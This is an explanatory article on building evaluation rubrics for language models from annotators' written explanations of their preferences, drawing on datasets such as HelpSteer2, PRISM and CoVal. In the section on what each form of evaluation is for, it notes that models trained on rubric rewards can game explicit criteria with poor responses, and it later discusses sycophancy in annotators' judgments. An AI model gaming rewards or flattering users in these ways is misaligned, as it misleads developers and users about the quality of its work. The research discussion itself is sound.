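# Deriving evaluation rubrics from annotators' written explanations of their preferences

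## Preference labels, written rationales and rubrics

An evaluation rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work and a rule for turning the verdicts into a score. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use rubrics to score their models' responses. Some of these rubrics are based on people's preferences. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt, pick the better one and explain their choice in writing. A language model then condenses many of these explanations into a short list of general criteria.

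One comparison from HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia, shows why annotators' explanations might be worth collecting. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) reproduces it in full. The prompt is nonsense: "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer reply opens with a line about respectful conversation, identifies "flurk" and "glooben" as the terms that need explaining, and asks for context. The annotator preferred the longer reply.

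The annotator's written reason for that choice was tone. The short reply came across as "a little snarky", the request for English seemed dismissive, and the longer reply was more open and accommodating. Anyone who saw only the choice would probably guess that the annotator preferred the extra detail. Both explanations predict the same choice here, but they would predict opposite choices between, say, a long curt reply and a short friendly one. Bell and colleagues conclude that preference annotations underdetermine the principles behind them. A large dataset eases the problem somewhat, because in some pairs the more detailed reply will have the worse tone. If detail and good tone usually occur together, though, more labels of the same kind do not help much.

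### Terms

A *preference label* records which of two responses an annotator judged better, and sometimes by how much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators could not call a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. In the flurk comparison, the annotator chose the weakest strength, "slightly better". Three to five people labelled most pairs, and their raw labels agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.489 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The team then kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pairs that still showed wide disagreement or no clear winner. Kappa rose to 0.878, which reflects both the annotators' agreement and the team's removal of disagreement.

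A *rationale* is an annotator's free-text explanation of their preference between two responses. A *criterion* is a general statement of what makes a response better, and it also applies to responses the annotator never saw. For example, "The first reply sounds snarky" belongs in a rationale, while "the response does not dismiss the user" is a criterion. A *rubric* is a set of criteria with a rule for using them to score a response.

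Many educators reserve "rubric" for a table that describes several levels of quality under each criterion, and call a list of yes/no questions a checklist. Language model researchers count checklists as rubrics. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call checklists atomic rubrics, and use "analytic" for rubrics that grade several dimensions separately. Some papers instead use the term *constitution*, meaning a short list of natural-language principles intended to hold for every prompt. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat a constitution and a rubric for a single prompt as the same object at two levels of generality.

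### Turning preferences into scores

A pile of preference labels does not yet rank anything. The usual tool for that is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives every competitor one score. The probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between A's score, *a*, and B's score, *b*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

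Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B. The odds are 64 to 36, or about 1.78, and A's score is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of the odds, about 0.575. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a gap of this size as 100 points. It fits its ratings the same way as the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. If B beats C by the same margin, the odds multiply to about 3.16, and the model's estimate of A's chance against C is 76%, although nobody has compared the two.

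Single scores cannot always represent people's preferences. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their votes. A less obvious problem is that the stronger of two closely related models tends to win more often than single scores imply, as Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* after examining 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while the two models' records against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Correcting for such pairs barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The scores therefore work well for ranking models but less well for estimating the exact odds between an old version of a model and its replacement, which is the comparison a developer usually cares about.

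The same formula, applied to responses instead of whole systems, also underlies most *reward models*, which assign a number to a single response so that a developer can train another model to raise that number. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is about 0.45 if the model scored the preferred response 0.575 higher than the other, and about 1.02 if it scored that response 0.575 lower. In one variant, Wang and colleagues multiplied the penalty by the strength of the preference, so that a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. For the flurk pair, such training would use the annotator's choice and a weight of one, but not the remark about tone.

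### Turning criteria into a score

Rubric scoring starts from a single response. Each criterion carries a weight, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, write out the common rule:

rubric score = sum of the weights of all satisfied criteria / sum of the positive weights

A made-up rubric for the flurk prompt shows the arithmetic.

| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
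|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user to clarify | +5 | yes | yes |
| Names the terms that need explaining | +3 | no | yes |
| Uses fewer than thirty words | +2 | yes | no |
| Sounds dismissive | −4 | yes | no |

The positive weights add up to 10. The short reply earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points and scores 0.3, and the long reply earns 5 + 3 = 8 points and scores 0.8. Without the last criterion, the short reply would score 0.7 and the long one would still win. So a rubric can score the preferred response higher even if it omits the annotator's reason, and a correct prediction on this pair is weak evidence that the rubric contains the right criteria.

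Under this rule, heavy penalties can push a score below zero. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions in finance and law, sets a model's average to zero if it is negative. To compare categories of criteria, it uses a second formula, in which a response also earns credit for each fault it avoids and the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of all weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent formula as a training reward. Under the second formula, the two flurk replies score 7/14, or 0.5, and 12/14, or about 0.86. Switching formulas never reverses the order of two replies to the same prompt under the same rubric, but it can change averages over many prompts because some rubrics list more faults than others.

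Both formulas treat criteria as independent. Dhole and colleagues object that evaluation often involves conditions and overrides. They give the example of a patient who mentions a penicillin allergy, for whom recommending amoxicillin without a warning is a serious error. A general rubric needs a branch that applies only to such patients, which a plain weighted sum does not have.

### Who decides whether a criterion holds

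A person can fill in the yes/no columns of such a table, but at scale an *LLM judge* usually does this. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the prompt, the response and a criterion, and returns a verdict. The term also covers a model that picks the better of two responses without any criteria.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists known faults of LLM judges. Their verdicts can change with the order of the options and vary between runs on the same input. When a judge assesses several criteria together, its verdict on one tends to affect its verdicts on the others. The paper recommends querying the judge separately for each criterion, shuffling the options, using a panel of judges, and allowing judges to answer that a criterion cannot be assessed.

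When criteria are carefully written, a model judge can agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. On 101 PRBench tasks, GPT-4.1 agreed with two experts at an average kappa of 0.605, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.589. However, PRBench's writers were instructed to make every criterion objective, and "sounds dismissive" would leave a judge far more room for interpretation than "names the terms that need explaining". The choice of judge can also affect a conclusion. When Rao and Callison-Burch scored three automated research systems with two judges, both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant under only one judge.

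### What each form of evaluation is for

Preference labels suit the ranking of whole systems. Voters don't need a theory of quality, and they can respond to things nobody thought to write down. However, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) observes that neither a reward model nor a table of win rates explains why people preferred one text to another.

Rubrics can also rank systems, but they are especially useful for diagnosing faults. On a group of PRBench legal criteria about corporate and international tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. A developer can act on that difference, but would have to guess at the fault from a lower overall rating alone.

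Either form can supply a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, receives a score for each and adjusts to earn higher scores. Shan and Shao list control as one advantage of rubrics here, because a developer can see which qualities earn reward and change their weights. However, the model can exploit explicit criteria by writing poor responses that satisfy the wording of every criterion, and training pushes it towards such responses if they are easier to produce than good ones.

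### Where a rubric comes from

Experts can write the rubric in advance. For PRBench, 182 finance and legal professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, with 10 to 30 criteria per task and weights from −10 to +10. Independent experts later endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. This method produces specific criteria of known origin, but it needs professional labour for every new task. Developers sometimes have a language model write the rubric instead. The prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives the model a question and a reference answer, and tells it to sort its criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall. Neither method uses anyone's preference between two responses, so these rubrics reflect a view of what ought to matter.

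A model can instead infer criteria from preference labels alone. In Findeis and colleagues' method, a language model reads each pair and its label, proposes principles that would explain the choice, and then tests which principles help to reproduce the labels. This works on any existing preference dataset, including the many without rationales. Findeis and colleagues describe the result as a lossy and non-unique compression of the data. For the flurk pair, the model could reasonably propose "prefer the more detailed response."

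The remaining route, condensation, turns many written rationales into a few criteria. Bell and colleagues do this with Grounded Constitutional AI, which derives principles from annotators' stated reasons and from general statements of values. They derive openness and a non-dismissive tone from the flurk rationale. Condensation requires more work from annotators than inference from labels, because they must write explanations, but it requires less expert labour than writing a rubric for each task. The argument for condensation assumes that written reasons contain information that labels lack.

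### What the evidence has to answer

Rationales may not report what drove the choice. The flurk annotator wrote about tone, but may have preferred the longer reply for its length and cited tone afterwards as a more presentable reason. HelpSteer2 contains a possible sign of influences that people would be unlikely to write down. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response people read last made the stronger impression. If reading order did have this effect, some annotators wrote rationales for choices that it had influenced.

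Condensing thousands of explanations into a few criteria loses information, and the usual filters favour common points. For instance, the method of Findeis and colleagues by default discards any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons. This removes oddities, but it would also remove a principle about a rare fault that every annotator considered disqualifying.

Testing whether people judge better with the resulting rubric than without it requires an outside standard, such as a known correct answer, the verdict of experts who had more time, or at least closer agreement between people who judge independently. Agreement with the original preference labels is not enough, because a rubric that reproduced those labels perfectly would also reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

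## What annotators write when asked why: evidence from datasets

Psychologists were deriving criteria from comparisons decades before anyone compared chatbots. In *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* (1955), George Kelly described a method called the repertory grid. The subject considers three people they know and says in what important way two of them are alike and different from the third. For example, two might be warm and the third businesslike. Kelly wanted both ends of the contrast because "warm" as opposed to "businesslike" is a different criterion from "warm" as opposed to "hostile". The subject then applies the contrast to everyone else on a list to fill one row of the grid.

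Preference datasets contain answers to a looser version of Kelly's question. The annotator usually compares two responses, explains the choice in ordinary prose, and never applies the reason to another pair. A row of Kelly's grid shows whether a contrast separates many items or only the three that prompted it. A rationale doesn't include this information, so whoever turns it into a criterion has to find out how widely it applies.

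### How researchers put the question

Researchers generally collect the rationale along with the choice or after it, so annotators write with a decision to defend. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closest to an exception in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Their 16 annotators, all with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of long AI-written research reports for more than 5,000 queries. Before reading either report, the annotator noted what the query called for, such as its sub-questions and scope. They then read both reports in full, compared them on four dimensions, picked one, and wrote one to three sentences on the main reason. The initial notes were already criteria of a kind, and the reports could not have influenced them. But the notes were scratch work, and annotators had to submit only the choice and the short justification.

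*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset on AI agents that send messages or posts for a user and may reveal private details in doing so. Annotators marked whether each of two candidate actions leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, then chose the better one and explained why. They saw an AI-written summary of the information in each response only after submitting their answers, and could then revise their labels and explanation. This order keeps the summary from influencing their first answers and still lets them fix plain oversights. However, the final explanation may combine an annotator's own reason with a point they noticed only after reading the summary.

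Some rationales cover a whole conversation. In PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, 1,500 people talked with language models and generally gave written feedback once, at the end. One of them complained that the model "was missing asking me questions". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has explanations for single comparisons. Its 3,603 annotators, from five countries, made 233,319 comparisons and explained 44% of them. One annotator praised a response for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace". A reader can check that remark against the responses being compared, but can't tell from the PRISM complaint which reply should have contained a question.

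Researchers also decide whether to name the dimensions of quality for annotators. Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, describe 1,242 comparisons from PrimeApe, a benchmark of human preferences and explanations. Annotators judged every pair separately for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained their judgments in writing. Naming the dimensions makes annotators consider truthfulness and safety, which they might otherwise have overlooked, but it means researchers can't learn which criteria annotators would have raised unprompted.

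The HelpSteer2 annotators wrote their explanations in a blank text box, but they had just rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In one rationale that Bell and colleagues reproduce, the annotator gives the verdict and then continues under the labels "Helpfulness:" and "Clarity:".

Length limits affect how many reasons annotators can give. Nvidia set no limit for HelpSteer2, but its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), asked for one or two sentences totalling 10 to 50 words. The first sentence had to state which response was better and by how much. The guidelines also ruled out lists, vague statements and first-person phrases such as "I think that". A short explanation is more likely to contain the deciding reason, while a long one contains more reasons but often doesn't indicate their relative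 importance. Even asking for one dominant reason does not always produce just one. The sample answer in Lv and colleagues' guidelines gives two: one report covers more of the requested sub-questions, and the other contradicts itself on the timeline.

Lv and colleagues collected thousands of these expert justifications but used them only for auditing and quality control. They then trained a model to write rubrics, and the only human judgments in its training were the majority choices. They rewarded the model when its rubric scored the preferred report higher, and adjusted the reward for format and for a language model's assessment of the rubric.

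### How many people explain the same pair

A researcher who has several rationales for one pair can check whether people who made the same choice had the same reason. Lv and colleagues had at least three annotators for every pair, and both HelpSteer datasets had at least three for nearly every pair. Tamber and colleagues had at least two for training items and at least three for test items. Community Alignment had at least ten on each of 2,582 prompts.

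PrimeApe's 15 annotators completed 87 tasks each on average, or roughly one annotator per comparison, which limits what its explanations can show. Mikhailov and colleagues ran a contest in which teams built systems to predict the annotators' choices and explain them. The winning system predicted 57.0% of the judgments correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated only 33.0% of the system's explanations as agreeing with the human ones. That figure is hard to interpret without a second annotator, because two people who agree on the better response may give different reasons. The winner used a model with one billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

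Having several rationales per pair helps only if the dataset keeps them. The public HelpSteer2 release keeps an average of 2.71 per pair. Wang and colleagues also prepared a smaller set with one rationale per pair, chosen at random from the annotators whose preference matched the overall result. The smaller set therefore omits the reasons of annotators who disagreed with that result.

### What the guidelines and the pairs leave to write about

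The HelpSteer2 annotators had a ranked list of criteria before they wrote anything. Instruction following came first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and tone was not on the list. When criteria conflicted, annotators were to favour the higher-ranked one. They were also to penalise unnecessary length and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers.

The guidelines also tied the strength of a preference to its reason. "Slightly better" was meant for minor differences or matters of personal preference between responses that were equal in instruction following and correctness. The annotator of the flurk pair chose "slightly better", so citing correctness would have contradicted the rating, and tone was one of the few other reasons available. A "much better" rating called for something like a factual error, an ignored instruction or a major difference in readability.

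The choice of pairs also limits the reasons annotators give, since people mostly explain differences they can see. Before annotation, Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors or disorganised citations and kept the two best for each query. This makes the comparison harder and more informative, but it also means that few annotators will have had reason to write "this report is wrong." A rubric condensed from such rationales might omit factual accuracy only because reports with evident errors had already been removed.

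PrivacyAlign's annotators saw the two candidate actions but not the full record of emails, files and memories the agent had worked from. Tamber and colleagues note that annotators mostly judged that a response had left something out when the other response included it. If both responses had omitted the same fact, the annotators probably would not have noticed.

Annotators also agreed poorly about omissions. They gave the same answer 75.8% of the time, which sounds high, but they marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting anything. Two people who marked responses at random at that rate would agree with probability 0.165² + 0.835², or about 72.4%. Kappa counts only agreement beyond that level:

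kappa ≈ (0.758 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) ≈ 0.12

Kappa was 0.558 for leaks, which annotators could see on the page. Tamber and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the rarity of omissions.

Answers sampled independently from a language model tend to express similar values, so an annotator with different values has no answer that reflects them and little to explain. For the opening prompt of each conversation, Community Alignment therefore includes three responses that one model wrote together, with instructions to represent diverse values, and a fourth, ordinary response. This gives annotators more to write about, but it also makes reasons about values more common than they would be with ordinary chatbot answers. Their frequency in the dataset therefore does not show how often such reasons matter in everyday use.

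### What the HelpSteer2 annotators wrote

HelpSteer2-Preference was the first open preference dataset on general topics to include justifications written by people. It contains 24,698 justifications, which average four sentences and 483 characters, or roughly 100 words by Wang and colleagues' estimate. Of these, 97.8% mention both responses, so the annotators did compare the two.

To find out what annotators discuss in their rationales, Wang and colleagues asked a language model yes/no questions about each rationale in the smaller set, which contains 6,618, one per pair. They also counted keywords, such as "accurate" and "wrong" for correctness. The HelpSteer3 paper later applied the same keyword lists to both datasets.

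| Topic | HelpSteer2, model's classification | HelpSteer2, keywords, 2024 | HelpSteer2, keywords, 2025 | HelpSteer3, keywords, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% | 11.0% | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% | 12.9% | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% | 3.5% | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% | 4.0% | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Complexity | 8.0% | 0.6% | 17.1% | 9.2% |

The two keyword counts for HelpSteer2 differ widely. Coherence rises from 3.5% to 66.5% with the same list of words, and the later paper does not comment on the difference. The 2025 figures look more plausible, since the list for coherence includes words as common as "clear", "direct" and "list", and the texts run to four sentences. But common words also produce false matches, such as "it is clear that Response 2 is wrong", which is not about coherence. These matches may partly explain why the model's classification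 gives less than half the later keyword figure.

Correctness is one of the two most common topics in every count, and complexity is the least common. The order of the other topics depends on the method. Helpfulness ranks first in the model's classification but fourth in the 2025 keyword count, probably because annotators can describe a response as helpful without using any of the six words on the keyword list.

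Every topic's share is lower in HelpSteer3 than in the 2025 count for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shorter explanations in HelpSteer3, which average 215 characters, less than half the HelpSteer2 average. The multilingual part has the shortest explanations, at 144 characters, and the lowest share for every topic. A topic's frequency therefore partly reflects how much annotators wrote, and a method that ranks criteria by frequency will give different results for long and short explanations even if the annotators' preferences are the same.

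The published rationales also leave out some of the annotators' doubts. In about 7.6% of the original texts, the annotator never said which response was better, and the team excluded these texts to keep the format uniform. Some of these annotators listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing them, and others wrote that the two responses were equally good. The rating scale had no option for a tie, so those annotators could record one only in the text box.

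### Why style and flattery hardly appear

Wang and colleagues also used a model to check the HelpSteer2 rationales for 24 other factors, taken from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. Most of the common factors were closely related to the five rated dimensions. The model labeled 63.7% of rationales as discussing how informative the responses were, and 38.0% as discussing how well written they were. Only 5.9% discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and politeness alone appeared in 0.6%. Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with the user's views or imitation of the user's writing style, appeared in 1.4%.

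Wang and colleagues take these low figures as a sign that their guidance worked and annotators focused on substance. However, they also cite earlier research, including Sharma and colleagues' paper, that found such factors substantially influence human judgments. The low shares could mean that the HelpSteer2 annotators resisted that influence, or that they were influenced but wrote about something else.

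Some pairs may also have offered no opportunity for flattery. One example in the guidelines is the prompt "Discuss the benefits of renewable energy sources", which contains no personal opinion.

Some evidence suggests that guidelines influence what annotators write. HelpSteer3's guidelines for programming tasks included an instruction to check whether code had enough comments. Words about length and detail appeared in 38.0% of the rationales for programming tasks, against 31.3% for general tasks, and Wang and colleagues think the instruction probably caused the difference. But the programming responses were also about a fifth longer, which would give annotators more reason to mention length regardless of the guidelines.

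Educational researchers found a similar pattern among people who mark essays. In comparative judgment, judges repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and their choices produce a ranking. They have no rubric, but they usually have a short description of the skill being assessed. Tine van Daal and colleagues (2019), in *Validity of Comparative Judgement to Assess Academic Writing*, coded judges' justifications for their decisions. Most of the arguments related directly to the skill description, but judges also drew on their own expertise. They differed in how much they did so and in what they considered good writing.

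Marije Lesterhuis and colleagues (2018) coded teachers' reasons in *When Teachers Compare Argumentative Texts* and found that the teachers considered several complex aspects of quality, such as argumentation and organisation. If the teachers' own accounts can be trusted, this is evidence against the suspicion that quick overall comparisons rest on spelling and other surface faults. Both studies suggest that a short official description shapes most of what people write but doesn't entirely replace their own standards.

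Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, annotators were normally supposed to let length directly affect the ranking only to break a tie, yet 31.2% of their rationales contain a word from the verbosity list. Some of those words, such as "detailed" and "comprehensive", may refer to completeness, which annotators were allowed to consider. The rest suggest that annotators sometimes mention things they were supposed to set aside.

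The rules annotators worked under discouraged some honest explanations. HelpSteer3 prohibited "I think that" and expected preferences to agree with the helpfulness ratings, so an annotator who simply liked the voice of one response would have had trouble saying so. Lv and colleagues warned their annotators against being swayed by length, formatting or the number of citations, and audited the written reasons. Such warnings may reduce the bias, but annotators also learn from them which reasons not to give, so a researcher cannot judge whether the warnings worked by counting how often those reasons appear. Measuring the bias would take an experiment that varies the length or tone of a response and holds everything else fixed.

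HelpSteer2's guidelines were less restrictive on this point. An example justification for a "slightly better" verdict cited "style and formatting". Annotators therefore had at least one official precedent for mentioning style, so deliberate concealment is a less convincing explanation than inattention.

### Reasons after reading and values stated in advance

People mention different things when they aren't judging a particular response. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants described in their own words the principles an AI system should follow whatever its task. Bell and colleagues searched those statements and the HelpSteer2 rationales for keywords on six themes.

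| Theme | HelpSteer2 rationales | PRISM statements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safe | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethical | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fair | 0.7% | 11.5% |

Tone is about seven times as common in the survey as in the rationales, and fairness about sixteen times. Directness is the only theme that appears more often in the rationales, perhaps because people notice padding mainly when they have to read it.

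The absolute figures are rough, because Bell and colleagues used only seven to nine keywords for most themes. The list for tone contains "polite", "rude" and "kind" but not "snarky" or "dismissive", and a search for "kind" also finds "what kind of". The flurk rationale counts only because it contains "polite" and "tone". For factual accuracy, the short list finds 25.1% in HelpSteer2, while Nvidia's longer list for correctness finds 67.7%. Still, Bell and colleagues applied the same lists to both sources, so missing synonyms alone are unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference.

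Bell and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' existing behaviour. If a model is already fair and inoffensive, two of its responses will seldom differ in fairness, so annotators will have little reason to mention it. Bell and colleagues call principles that come from such comparisons *contextual*, and principles that people hold in advance *general*. One PRISM participant asked for no "vile or unethical responses" and also wanted the system to remember past conversations. Comparing two replies to a single prompt would rarely reveal the first preference and could not reveal the second.

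The explanation is plausible, but other differences between the two sources could produce much of the same gap. The survey asked for principles, which invites words like "fair" and "respectful". HelpSteer2 asked different people about particular responses, after giving them a ranked list of priorities that included neither fairness nor tone. Nobody has yet asked the same people both questions under the same instructions, and Bell and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of statement from a single population. For now, a theme's absence from the rationales is poor evidence that annotators don't care about it. The absence of safety from HelpSteer3's rationales would be no evidence at all, because the team filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses beforehand.

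Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried a method between the two in *CoVal*. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked four responses to a value-laden prompt. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. Participants had the responses fresh in mind, but they were asked what a good response to the prompt should do, so they did not have to defend their ranking. They could also object to faults that none of the four responses had. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion penalises hinting that poorer people are lazy.

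A criterion written this way needs less rewriting than a rationale, but it is less closely tied to the writer's choice. A participant could rank the responses by tone and then give high ratings to criteria about evidence. The six ready-made criteria may also have influenced what participants wrote, much as the rating scales did in HelpSteer2.

Hitzig and colleagues cleaned the texts by removing entries such as "Yes" and "+1", along with self-contradictory ones like "be neutral and take a position on one side". About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained, and many of them conflict. For example, one prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion, the model should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user requests it, while under another it should include the relevant Islamic context.

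## Methods for condensing rationales into criteria

CoVal's 15,000 criteria are far too many to apply one by one, and the rationales in HelpSteer2 still have to be turned into criteria. To condense either collection, researchers have to decide which remarks make the same point. They can compare the wording of the remarks or the judgments that came with them. These two methods sometimes give different results, because people can praise the same quality and still prefer different responses.

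### Grouping readers by their grades

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, relied mainly on the judgments. To find out why people disagree about student essays, they recruited 53 readers from six fields: English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The readers, who had no common standard, sorted 300 papers by college freshmen into nine grades and wrote comments on them. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven or more.

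The team then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that would explain a table of correlations. Every reader gets a *loading* on every factor, a number for how strongly that factor shows in the reader's grades. In the simplest version, where the factors are uncorrelated, the expected correlation between readers *i* and *j* is

r(i, j) = λ(i, 1) × λ(j, 1) + λ(i, 2) × λ(j, 2) + …

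where λ(i, 1) is reader *i*'s loading on factor 1. Two readers who both load 0.6 on one factor and zero on the rest should correlate at 0.36. A third reader who loads only on a different factor should not correlate with either of them. The calculation uses grades alone, so readers who reward the same papers end up together whatever they wrote.

The analysis produced five "schools of thought" among the readers. A factor is only a column of numbers, so the team needed the readers' comments to work out what each school valued. They named the factors ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. The largest school, with 16 readers, cared most about ideas. However, more than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to a single reader, so no list of shared criteria could have reproduced it.

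If many readers mention spelling but it has no effect on their grades, this approach, unlike counting remarks, will not treat spelling as a factor. The groups' names are less reliable than the groups themselves. If some readers shared a taste for long papers but wrote about ideas, the analysis would group them correctly, but the researchers would misname the group. The method also needs many people to judge the same items, and HelpSteer2 has too few annotators per pair to find such groups.

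Diederich later turned the factors into a rubric. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, describes it as eight criteria scored on five-point scales, with the scores weighted and added up, and says that researchers used it widely for more than two decades. The rubric included items that the 1961 report had not listed, such as handwriting. The factors had described how readers differed, but in the rubric they became criteria that every reader had to weigh together.

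Several writing scholars, including Haswell, criticised the 1961 study as reductive. In 2014 Haswell was more sympathetic, and argued that Diederich intended the scale as a "common vocabulary" for teachers who disagreed about a paper. That fits the original report, whose purpose was to reveal differences of opinion rather than to make the readers unanimous.

### Questions that separate better from worse

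With most rating scales, a rater matches a performance to a verbal description. Upshur and Turner (1995), in *Constructing rating scales for second language tests*, thought this worked badly in classrooms, where students differ little and teachers seldom get training in using a scale. They proposed building the scale from sample performances. A group of teachers divides a handful of performances into a better and a worse half, discusses what separates the halves, and writes the simplest yes/no question that reproduces the division. The teachers then do the same within each half. A rater using the finished scale answers two or three questions to reach a score.

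A hypothetical set of branching yes-or-no questions for chatbot replies might begin with "Does the reply deal with what the user asked?" If it does, the next question could be "Would the user feel welcome to ask more?" If not, it could be "Does the reply at least say what it couldn't answer?" Three yes-or-no answers can separate at most eight levels of quality.

The combination rule here is a decision tree, so a question can apply to weak replies alone. Dhole and colleagues criticized weighted sums for lacking such branches. The procedure also tests each reason as soon as someone gives it. If sorting the samples by "it flows better" doesn't reproduce the teachers' division, they have to reword the reason or admit that they divided the samples on some other basis.

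Primary school teachers used the method to build two speaking tests for their district, and 255 sixth-grade learners of English took them. At a Turkish university, trained raters later scored recordings of 30 learners more consistently with a scale of this type than with an analytic one. But each scale is meant for one task and one population, and its questions come from very few samples. Evaluating a general chatbot would require a great many such scales, or much vaguer questions.

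### Coding by hand

Social scientists often use *thematic analysis* to study text, a method Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out in a 2006 guide for psychologists. The researcher attaches a short label, or code, to each passage that makes a relevant point, groups related codes, and names each group as a theme. Two researchers may code the same texts separately to check whether they agree.

Bell and colleagues derived a list of themes from a small set of 102 survey answers. Researchers coded 38 of the answers twice, settled their disagreements and agreed on one list. They then divided up the remaining answers, which produced no new themes. In a second set of texts, three new themes appeared partway through, so the researchers recoded everything they had already done.

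That kind of rereading is practical for a hundred short answers but not for a dataset the size of HelpSteer2. The automated methods keep the sequence of coding, grouping and naming but use language models for most of the work.

### One rationale through Grounded Constitutional AI

Bell and colleagues' pipeline, Grounded Constitutional AI, takes its rationales from a subset of HelpSteer2. In one example, the user asks the model to "act as an explainer" and go into depth about a topic, but doesn't name it. Both responses agree and ask for the topic. The second also promises simple language, examples, smaller steps and a closing summary. The annotator judged it slightly better because its plan was more structured and detailed and its outline clearer.

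A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, first rewrites the rationale as general principles. Its instructions are to leave out specifics and to write only one principle unless the rationale clearly contains several. For the explainer rationale, it wrote two principles, "provide a clear and detailed plan or outline to enhance helpfulness" and "use structured and specific information to improve clarity and reduce confusion".

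Rewriting the explanation as principles has already lost some information. The annotator wrote "slightly better", but neither principle records that the preference was slight. The user had not yet chosen a topic, which is a good time to offer a plan, but the general principle would also favour an outline in reply to someone who wanted a date or a phone number. The rewriting kept "helpfulness" and "clarity", which the annotator had used as headings.

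Next, an embedding model converts each principle into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, *u* and *v*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The clustering algorithm starts with every principle in its own cluster and keeps merging the closest clusters until none are close enough to merge. Bell and colleagues set the threshold at 0.42. This is presumably a distance, equal to 1 minus the cosine, because they describe 0.3 as stricter, although they call it a similarity threshold. Two single principles would then merge if their cosine was above 0.58.

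Inverse Constitutional AI, the label-only method that the team built on, uses a clustering algorithm that needs the number of clusters in advance. This leaves duplicate principles in separate clusters if the number is too high and groups unrelated principles together if it is too low. The team used a threshold instead, so the number of clusters, 622, followed from the data.

The paper doesn't list the 622 clusters, so the rest of the explainer example is hypothetical. Suppose the principle about an outline has a cosine of 0.70 with "describe the steps before starting" and 0.50 with "use headings and bullet points". The distances are 0.30 and 0.50, so it is grouped with the first principle and not the second. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the annotators behind these principles would have preferred the same responses.

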